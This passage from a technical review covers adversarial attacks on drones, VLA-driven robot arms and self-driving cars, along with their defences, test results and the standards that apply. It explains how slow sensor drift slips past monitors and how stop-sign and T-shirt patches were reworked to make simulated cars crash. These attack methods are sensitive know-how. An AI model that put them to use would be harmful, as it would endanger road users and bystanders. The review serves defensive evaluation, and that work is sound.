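where *b* is an allowance for ordinary error. The monitor raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *τ*. In the drone example, suppose *b* is 0.3 metres and *τ* is 3 metres. The drift of 0.1 metres per step now raises an alarm after 24 steps, when the estimate is only 2 metres off.

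A slower drift can still pass, but the test limits the damage. The filter moves the estimate by 0.2*r* at each step. Over *N* steps without an alarm, the gaps can add up to at most *τ* + *Nb*, so the false signal can move the estimate by at most

0.2(*τ* + *Nb*)

For 300 steps, this limit is 18.6 metres. With the single-reading test, the gap could stay just under 3 metres throughout, which would move the estimate by almost 180 metres. Reducing the limit further requires a smaller *b*, which causes more false alarms unless the model predicts the drone's motion more accurately.

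SAVIOR uses nonlinear equations of motion, while the earlier control-invariants method used linear ones. In one test, SAVIOR raised an alarm 0.2 seconds after a GPS attack began. On a model car that followed a painted line by camera, it took 0.1 seconds to detect a false shift of half a metre. When Quinonez and colleagues attacked a drone's gyroscope, SAVIOR detected nearly all the attacks with a false-alarm rate below 2 percent. The linear method detected almost as many, but with a false-alarm rate of about 40 percent.

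They also tested the strongest attack that each monitor would fail to detect. A 20-second attack on the altitude reading crashed the drone monitored by the linear method. With SAVIOR, the altitude changed slowly, and the drone returned to its intended height when the attack stopped. To avoid detection by SAVIOR, the attacker had to keep the false readings close enough to the true altitude for the drone to survive.

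Like an attack, wind moves the drone in ways it wasn't commanded to move, and a simulated gust set off false alarms in SAVIOR. Adding a wind sensor to the simulation prevented them, but on a real drone the sensor would add weight. The real test flights took place without significant wind, so the false alarm rate outdoors could be higher than the figures above. The monitor used only about 5.4 percent of the drone's processor time.

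A drone that detects an attack on one of its sensors still has to keep flying. *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Kate and colleagues, 2020) describes a technique that replaces the attacked sensor's readings with predictions from a model of the vehicle. The technique prevented crashes in tests on six robotic vehicles, including a real quadrotor and a rover. When the attacked sensor measures position, the technique is probably more useful for landing than for continuing the mission, because the predictions drift much as inertial estimates do.

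### Robot arms that turn images into movements

Some newer robot arms use a vision-language-action (VLA) model instead of a separate detector, tracker and planner. The model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate" and outputs the arm's next movement. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) describe the usual design in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. A visual encoder turns each small square of the image into a list of numbers, a language encoder does the same for each piece of the instruction, and a large model combines the lists into an action.

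This design leaves less for a monitor to check. PercepGuard, for example, relies on an object's class and bounding box, and a VLA model need not produce either. Many models also share their visual encoders. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of over 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn that a weakness in a shared encoder carries over to every system built on it. Robots from different makers can therefore fail for the same reason. Shared encoders may also help explain why the printed patch in *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) transferred between models in tests on five robot policies.

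An attacker may not need to observe the whole task. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) made patches using only the first part of the arm's movement. Each patch stayed fixed for the rest of the task and still significantly reduced task success in simulation and on real robots.

### Adversarial fine-tuning of the visual encoder

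Xu and colleagues' defence retrains only the visual encoder. As in the min-max objective, training alternates between improving a patch and updating the encoder. The encoder learns to produce nearly the same output for a patched image as the original encoder did for the clean version, and to leave its output for clean images unchanged. Training regularly restarts the patch from random pixels so that the encoder doesn't learn to resist just one pattern. In simulation, the retrained encoder also made OpenVLA, a publicly available VLA model, significantly more resistant to two older patch attacks.

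In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of fine-tuning on PiPER, a real tabletop arm, with 100 trials for each task and condition.

| Task | No patch, original model | Printed patch, original model | Printed patch, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 82% | 29% | 59% |
| Open a drawer | 70% | 22% | 50% |
| Stack a cube | 64% | 18% | 43% |
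| Long task | 56% | 12% | 42% |
| Average | 68.0% | 20.3% | 48.5% |

Fine-tuning recovered a little over half of the lost success. The results don't include the fine-tuned arm without a patch, so they don't show how much the defence reduced ordinary performance on real hardware. In simulation, it usually fell by 1 to 3 percentage points.

Fine-tuning against EDPA, Xu and colleagues' patch attack, gave much weaker protection against AGSD, an attack that the fine-tuning did not include. The next table gives success rates for OpenVLA on two sets of simulated tasks, including results for SARF, an alternative way of fine-tuning.

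| Tasks | Model | No attack | EDPA | AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Original | 79.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Goal | Fine-tuned on EDPA | 77.2% | 60.4% | 2.8% |
| Goal | Fine-tuned with SARF | 79.0% | 74.6% | 73.0% |
| Long | Original | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Long | Fine-tuned on EDPA | 51.0% | 27.6% | 1.0% |
| Long | Fine-tuned with SARF | 53.4% | 46.0% | 43.2% |

In Xu and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuning helped against two older attacks but gave almost no protection against AGSD. A developer who tested only the older attacks could easily have concluded that the defence worked against attacks in general. SARF did well against both attacks in the table, but SARF and AGSD come from the same earlier paper, by some of the same researchers, so AGSD is probably not a fair test of how SARF would handle an unfamiliar attack.

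Adaptive attacks also lowered the scores. For a later version of OpenVLA with two cameras, fine-tuning raised success on the long tasks from 10.0 to 85.2 percent against patches made for the original model. New patches made for the fine-tuned model cut success to 43.8 percent. On the Goal tasks, they cut it less, from 96.2 to 85.4 percent.

The second camera protected the original model less than the results with one patch at a time suggest. On the long tasks, the model succeeded 93.2 percent of the time without a patch, 68.4 percent with a patch in the main camera's view and 48.2 percent with one in the wrist camera's view. With both patches it succeeded 10 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 35 percent expected if the patches had reduced success independently. The rate was probably lower because each camera had been compensating for the other.

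### Reusing a defence on another task

Robot developers often specialize a model for each task, and repeating the defensive fine-tuning every time takes a lot of computing (50,000 training steps in these experiments). Zhang and colleagues therefore tried to copy the protection from one task to another. They subtracted the original encoder's parameters from the fine-tuned encoder's and added the difference to the encoder of a model for a different task.

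A change learned on one set of tasks raised success under attack on the Goal tasks from 22.2 to 87.2 percent, but averaging the changes from two sets of tasks raised it to only 76.6 percent. The two changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancelled out and their average was about a quarter shorter than the originals. Scaling the average back up to the originals' mean length raised success to 95.4 percent, close to the 96.2 percent from fine-tuning on the task itself. Doubling the average was too much, and success fell to 74.2 percent.

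On the real arm, the copied defence had a success rate of 45.8 percent and direct fine-tuning 48.5 percent. With 400 trials for each, a difference that small could be due to chance. The method works only between models with the same architecture and starting parameters, and it also copies the defence's weaknesses. When the copied change came from EDPA training, success under AGSD was at most 2 percent.

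### Comparing the camera with the joints

A robot arm has one advantage over a car in checking its camera. Sensors in its joints measure how far each one has turned, and geometry then gives the position of the hand. For an arm with two joints in a flat plane and segments of length *l*<sub>1</sub> and *l*<sub>2</sub>, the hand's horizontal position is

*x* = *l*<sub>1</sub>cos *θ*<sub>1</sub> + *l*<sub>2</sub>cos(*θ*<sub>1</sub> + *θ*<sub>2</sub>)

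where *θ*<sub>1</sub> and *θ*<sub>2</sub> are the joint angles. A printed patch can't change these measurements, so a conflict between them and the image is evidence of a problem.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) uses this kind of check to detect attacks and intervene during the task. In simulation, three patch attacks cut the success rate to 0–7 percent, and the defence raised it to 42–73 percent, depending on the attack and the tasks. But joint readings contain no information about the cup or the plate, so a patch that changed only how the model represents the cup might not create a conflict, and the arm could still reach for the wrong place.

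### Limits that don't depend on recognition

Factories have long protected people from robots without requiring the robot to understand the scene. A safety laser scanner sweeps a flat area around the machine, and anything that enters a set zone makes the robot slow down or stop. The scanner doesn't classify the object. Engineers work out the size of the zone from how fast a person can approach and how long the robot takes to stop:

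*distance* = *approach speed* × *total stopping time* + *margin*

At a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second and a total stopping time of 0.5 seconds, the zone has to extend at least 0.8 metres plus the margin. If the scanner works, the robot stops before a walking person reaches it, whether an adversarial patch, a software bug or a bad instruction caused the movement. The stop has to bypass the computer that runs the learned model, because otherwise one fault could disable both the model and the stop.

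Stopping is normally safe here and a false detection only interrupts production, so the scanner can use the equivalent of the "any sensor" rule, which would make a car brake far too often.

Robots that work within reach of people often have speed and force limits instead. In a simple model of a collision, the body behaves like a spring and the peak force is

*F* = *v*√(*μk*)

where *v* is the speed of contact, *k* is the stiffness of the body part and *μ* combines the moving masses of the arm and the body part. With *μ* at 8 kilograms and *k* at 25,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is about 450 newtons at 1 metre a second and 110 newtons at a quarter of that speed. A speed limit enforced outside the VLA model therefore limits the force of a blow even if an attacker has complete control of the model's output.

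These limits protect people from being hit but don't prevent task failures. The PiPER arm would have failed just as often with a force limit. The limits also assume blunt contact, but a knife or a pan of hot oil can injure someone at very low speed and force. A flat scanner beam can miss a person who leans over it. Certification mainly covers component faults and foreseeable interference, so it is weak evidence that a scanner would resist deliberate laser spoofing. However, an attacker trying to hurt someone would have to defeat the scanner as well as the learned model.

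Fixed zones suit a machine that stays in one place, but a robot that helps someone out of bed has to touch them, and one that works in a kitchen would stop every time somebody walked past. For drones, the nearest equivalent is a geofence, a boundary that the flight software is meant to keep the drone from crossing. It relies on the drone's estimated position, so the slow drift described above could carry the drone across the boundary without triggering it. Low weight and propeller guards reduce the harm from a collision even when that estimate is wrong. At 10 metres a second, a 250-gram drone carries 12.5 joules of kinetic energy and a 2-kilogram drone carries 100.

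## Layered defences and the evidence for them

No defence described so far stops every attack, so a developer might combine several. A car could use an adversarially trained detector, compare its camera and LiDAR data, and monitor each track over time. An attack would then have to pass all three layers. If each layer stops 90 percent of attacks and the layers fail independently, 0.1 percent of attacks would get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

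Without independence, the calculation has to use conditional probabilities:

*P*(passes all) = *P*(A) × *P*(B | A) × *P*(C | A and B)

Here *P*(B | A) is the share of attacks that pass layer B among those that have already passed layer A. Layers, like sensors, can share weaknesses that lead to common-cause failures. If half of the attacks that pass one layer also pass the next, then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent, pass all three, which is 25 times the independent figure. A fourth layer of the same kind would reduce this only to 1.25 percent.

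The rooftop-object study is one of the few to measure two defences in sequence. Adversarial training stopped about 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but feature denoising then stopped only 28 percent of the rest.

Even if an attack has only a 0.1 percent chance of passing every layer, the defence offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If an attacker tests *N* different designs and each has a probability *p* of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For 100 designs, that is about 10 percent when *p* is 0.1 percent and 92 percent when *p* is 2.5 percent. The attacker can then reuse the design that worked. An adaptive attacker does better than this because the search is not random, as with the umbrella attack that almost completely evaded PercepGuard.

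Layered defences help most when an attacker needs something different to get past each layer. A printed patch may fool a camera detector, but if the system also checks the camera against LiDAR, the attacker has to build a solid object or spoof the second sensor. When choosing layers, developers should therefore consider both what an attacker would need to get past each one and the share of past attacks it stops.

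The 0.1 percent figure assumes that the car responds if any layer detects an attack, so false alarms also accumulate. If a car ran both PercepGuard, which raises false alarms on 5 percent of normal tracks, and VOGUES, which does so on 1.8 percent, at least one would raise a false alarm on 5 to 6.8 percent of normal tracks, depending on how much their errors overlap. Requiring both to flag a track would cut this to 1.8 percent at most, but an attacker would then need to evade only one of them.

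### Stop signs the car still obeyed

The rest of the driving system can also act as a layer of defence, because a car can respond correctly even if its detector misses an object in many frames. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* for three published attacks that hide stop signs, using five combinations of attack and detector.

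Researchers printed altered stop signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres along a real road, and measured the detection rate in each of nine distance ranges. In a simulator, they dropped stop-sign detections to match those rates while a car with a standard tracker, planner and controller approached the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. They made ten runs per setting, each from a different starting position.

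On average, the attacks hid the sign in about 45 percent of frames, and the most effective one hid it in 71.2 percent. None made the car pass the stop line. The team left out settings in which the car ran the sign even without an attack.

The detector scores were misleading partly because they included distances at which the detector (YOLO v2) did not find an unaltered sign either. The 71.2 percent is an average over all nine distance ranges, and more than three-quarters of it comes from these distances, which are beyond 20 metres. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

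What matters is whether the car is tracking the sign when it has to start braking. At speed *v* and deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

*d* = *v*²/2*a*

A vehicle braking at 6 m/s² needs about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. An attack that hides a sign only within that distance comes too late to prevent the stop, and one that works only from farther away leaves the tracker time to find the sign.

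Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks to concentrate on the distances that decide whether the car stops.

| Detector | Speed | Sign missed, original attack | Violations, original | Sign missed, redesigned attack | Violations, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 71.2% | 0% | 87.8% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 100% |
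| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 100% |

Detector scores can be a poor guide to how the car will behave. The original attack on YOLO v2 scored 71.2 percent but caused no violations, while a redesigned attack on YOLO v5 scored only 62.3 percent and succeeded in every run at 35 mph. Adding just one part of the redesign to the YOLO v2 attack raised its score by only 3 points, to 74.2 percent, but the car then ran the stop sign in nine runs out of ten.

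The outcome also depended on parts of the car that the attack did not target. At 35 mph, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 m/s². With a gentler limit of 3.4 m/s², the car ran the sign in 20 percent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 percent with Autoware's. Softening the braking for comfort could therefore let a previously unsuccessful attack succeed, even if the detector stayed the same.

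Although the original attacks failed against other targets, an existing adversarial T-shirt made the simulated car hit a pedestrian in 47 percent of runs on average. The redesigned version did so in 82 percent.

These results come from one simulated driving system, and the attackers had white-box knowledge. The simulator also dropped each detection independently at random, although real misses tend to come in runs. If a detector missed 10 percent of frames independently, a tracker that deletes a sign after six misses in a row would almost never delete it, but it might if the misses came in runs. The zeros in the table could therefore understate the danger of the original attacks. On the other hand, the simulated car had no LiDAR and no long-term memory for signs, which several of the commercial cars tested later had.

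### Driving models without boxes or tracks

PercepGuard and VOGUES both rely on boxes and tracks produced by other software. An end-to-end driving model, which learns to turn sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering, throttle and braking, may never produce either. Some designs do output objects along the way, as Waymo's fusion encoder does, so whether these defences have the input they need depends on the model.

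In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked Transfuser and Interfuser, two driving models that combine cameras with LiDAR, in the CARLA driving simulator. The three attacks altered only the camera images. One blurred them, as sound waves aimed at a camera's stabilizer can do. Another added faint patterns that detectors mistake for objects, and the third added coloured strips like those caused by electromagnetic interference.

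The test was closed-loop, on a 1,130-metre route with dense traffic. CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. Transfuser scored 100 without an attack. The attacks left its LiDAR data intact, but with every frame blurred, it completed 65 percent of the route, had 11 collisions, ran 3 red lights and scored 0.13. Blurring only about two frames a second cut its score to 36, with two collisions.

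Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts its actions, and its score generally fell less under attack, but continuous blur still cut the score from 74 to 1.5. It scored only 74 without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. In several attacked runs it finished the route and scored 100, so a higher score did not always mean better perception.

Closed-loop scores need to be interpreted as carefully as detector scores. Under the strongest continuous interference, Transfuser scored 0.26, about the same as under continuous blur. But in the interference run it covered only 3 metres of the route and committed no offence, while the blurred run included 11 collisions. The results also varied erratically. Weak interference in every frame cut Transfuser's score to 13, while stronger interference in every fourth frame left it at 100. Each figure appears to come from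 a single run, and one collision with a vehicle removes 40 percent of the score, so small differences mean little.

### Comparing cameras and frames with AD²

Sahu and colleagues propose AD², a monitor that works without access to the driving model. It takes images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. A small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One attention module compares images across the three cameras, another compares them across the two moments, and a final layer labels the current images as normal or as one of the three attacks.

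The AD² detector correctly labelled all 4,450 test pairs from a route that was not in the training data. It took 0.16 milliseconds per pair and had about a twentieth as many parameters as the next most accurate detector, which scored 98.1 percent.

The perfect score covers only the three attacks AD² was trained on, and the attackers did not adapt to AD². The test also included pairs of successive frames that were both attacked. Such frames can be consistent with each other, so AD² may partly recognize what each attack looks like instead of relying on inconsistency. If so, it could miss an unfamiliar attack. A general method for finding unusual images distinguished blurred frames from normal ones fairly well, but not frames altered by the other two attacks, which suggests that new attacks of those two kinds would be hard to detect without examples.

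The test was also too short to establish a useful false-alarm rate. It included only 1,780 normal pairs. By the statistical rule used earlier for redundant sensors, no false alarms in that many independent trials means the rate is probably below 0.17 percent. At 20 frames a second, that could still mean up to about 120 false alarms an hour.

The researchers did not let AD² control the car's response. They suggest switching to a backup controller that parks the car safely, but leave this to future work. Their results therefore don't show that the car would avoid a collision after AD² correctly labels an attack.

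### Planners that choose among candidate paths

A newer type of end-to-end model scores a fixed set of possible paths using features from the camera images, then follows the path with the highest score. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing the top-scoring path is a weak point. If a safe path scores 4.1 and an unsafe one scores 3.9, a change in the image only has to shift the difference by a little over 0.2 to reverse the choice. A small change in the scores can then abruptly change the car's motion.

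The researchers attacked four planners, using full knowledge of each model. Their attack, DERAIL, could change every pixel of the front camera's image by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. It searched for changes that pushed the planner towards paths that were too fast, too far to one side or too abrupt. The table shows the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision that was the car's fault. DP-Attacker, an earlier attack, had the same pixel limits but was designed to raise the model's training error instead of making it drive dangerously.

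| Planner | Candidate paths | No attack | DP-Attacker | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Small set | 1.0% | 21.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 11.3% | 17.9% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 9.5% | 30.8% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 7.9% | 7.5% | 25.8% |

The last row shows why the choice of attack matters. A developer who tested GTRS-Dense only against DP-Attacker would have found no increase in collisions, but DERAIL more than tripled them.

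GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense have separate outputs that score each path for collisions, time to collision and staying on the road. These outputs all use the same features from the same images, so one altered image can corrupt them together, and they should not be counted as independent layers of defence. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend adding a safety filter between the scores and the chosen path. To add much protection, the filter would need data the attack did not alter, such as radar or LiDAR measurements of the space ahead.

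A patch that works in many scenes did less damage. The researchers digitally placed one patch on surrounding vehicles, covering half of each vehicle's bounding box. The collision rate rose from 1.3 to 13.6 percent for DiffusionDrive but only from 9.3 to 10.7 percent for GTRS-DP. They did not print the patch or test it on a road.

The attack success rates in this study are a poor measure of safety. DERAIL had a 100 percent success rate against all four planners, but collision rates ranged from 26 to 51 percent. Patches with random patterns had success rates of 42 to 55 percent while collisions hardly changed, probably because even a slight fall in the driving score counted as a success. The paper's conclusion also gives 60.4 percent as the highest collision rate, but in its results that figure is the rate of leaving the road.

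The test used NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded scenes in which other traffic does not react to the car. The planner makes one plan per scene, so it cannot correct a bad path when the next image arrives. A closed-loop test might produce fewer collisions, or more if the attacker could keep altering the images.

### What standards and regulations require

Several standards and regulations cover parts of this problem. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have an approved system for managing cybersecurity and to assess and reduce the risks to each type of vehicle. ISO/SAE 21434 sets out the engineering work this involves throughout a vehicle's life, including threat analysis. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as low sun blinding a camera. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles. UL 4600 covers the safety case, a structured argument,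 supported by evidence, that an autonomous vehicle is acceptably safe.

An adversarial patch on a sign straddles the division between safety and security. It resembles the hazards in ISO 21448 because the camera works as designed and nobody has broken into the car's computers. But someone caused the problem deliberately, which makes it a security matter. A developer could assign it to the safety team or the security team, or each team could leave it to the other.

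These five documents mainly govern how developers work and what they must justify. A numerical pass mark, such as a maximum success rate for adversarial examples, would be unusual under that approach, but the detailed texts could still contain one.

The newest rules, which a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026, apply specifically to automated driving. They consist of a UN Regulation, under which countries recognize each other's vehicle approvals, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible simulations, track and road tests, continuous monitoring after release, and a data recorder. They must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human.

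The UN Regulation was not yet in force in late 2026. Under the United Nations (2026) treaty notice, dated 30 July, the regulation is adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The earliest date is therefore the end of January 2027, consistent with the January date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). WAM's estimate of about a month can't be right for this regulation. Guidance on applying both sets of rules was still in draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

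These rules, too, seem unlikely to set a pass mark for performance against adversarial examples. In a March 2026 session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also reports that the rules set no single performance threshold.

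The human-driver standard could still apply to some attacks. A car that runs a stop sign because of a sticker that would not fool a person has driven worse than a competent human. But if the comparison uses average crash rates, attacks may be too rare to affect the result.

The flexible approach is well justified because a fixed set of test patches would soon be out of date and developers could train on it. But it relies heavily on the authority examining the safety case closely. A manufacturer could present three layers that each stop 90 percent of attacks and multiply the failure rates to get 0.1 percent. The authority should ask how many of the attacks that passed the first layer also passed the others.

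### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test of layered defences would attack the complete system. The developer would freeze the software beforehand, and the attackers would know how every layer works and have enough time to search for inputs that pass all of them. The testers would report the attackers' success rate with each layer switched off in turn, to show how much each adds. They would also state the attackers' limits, such as the size of a patch or the number of sensors they may spoof, since even certified robustness holds only within stated limits.

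Simulation can cover thousands of scenes, but some attacks must also be tested on a track with real sensors, in rain and at night as well as on dry days. Even if an attack fails in all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 10 percent takes about 30 attempts without a success. The track tests should also include an ordinary version of each object, like the plain umbrella in the drone tests.

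Evaluations should mainly report how the car behaves in closed-loop tests, with separate figures for collisions, near misses and needless hard braking. A combined score can hide the difference between a car that stops after 3 metres and one that has 11 collisions. Wang and colleagues' study comes closest to this approach, but it tested attacks on an undefended detector and left testing of existing defences to future work.

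Measuring a monitor's false alarm rate takes far more driving than a research dataset contains. A developer could run the monitor in shadow mode across a fleet, where 3,000 cars driving ten hours each would cover 30,000 hours in a day. If the monitor would not have caused a needless hard stop in that time, its rate of such stops would probably be below one in 10,000 hours. The driving would have to include different seasons and cities, because a day without false alarms in Phoenix reveals little about how the monitor performs in snow. A new software release could also change the result.

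Independent testers should choose the attacks and publish the results even if the defence fails. Developers and researchers tend to test their own defence against the attacks it was built to stop, as the different scores PercepGuard received from its inventors and from a rival team suggest. Testers would need confidential access to the software, and could withhold the details of a successful attack until the developer had fixed the flaw.
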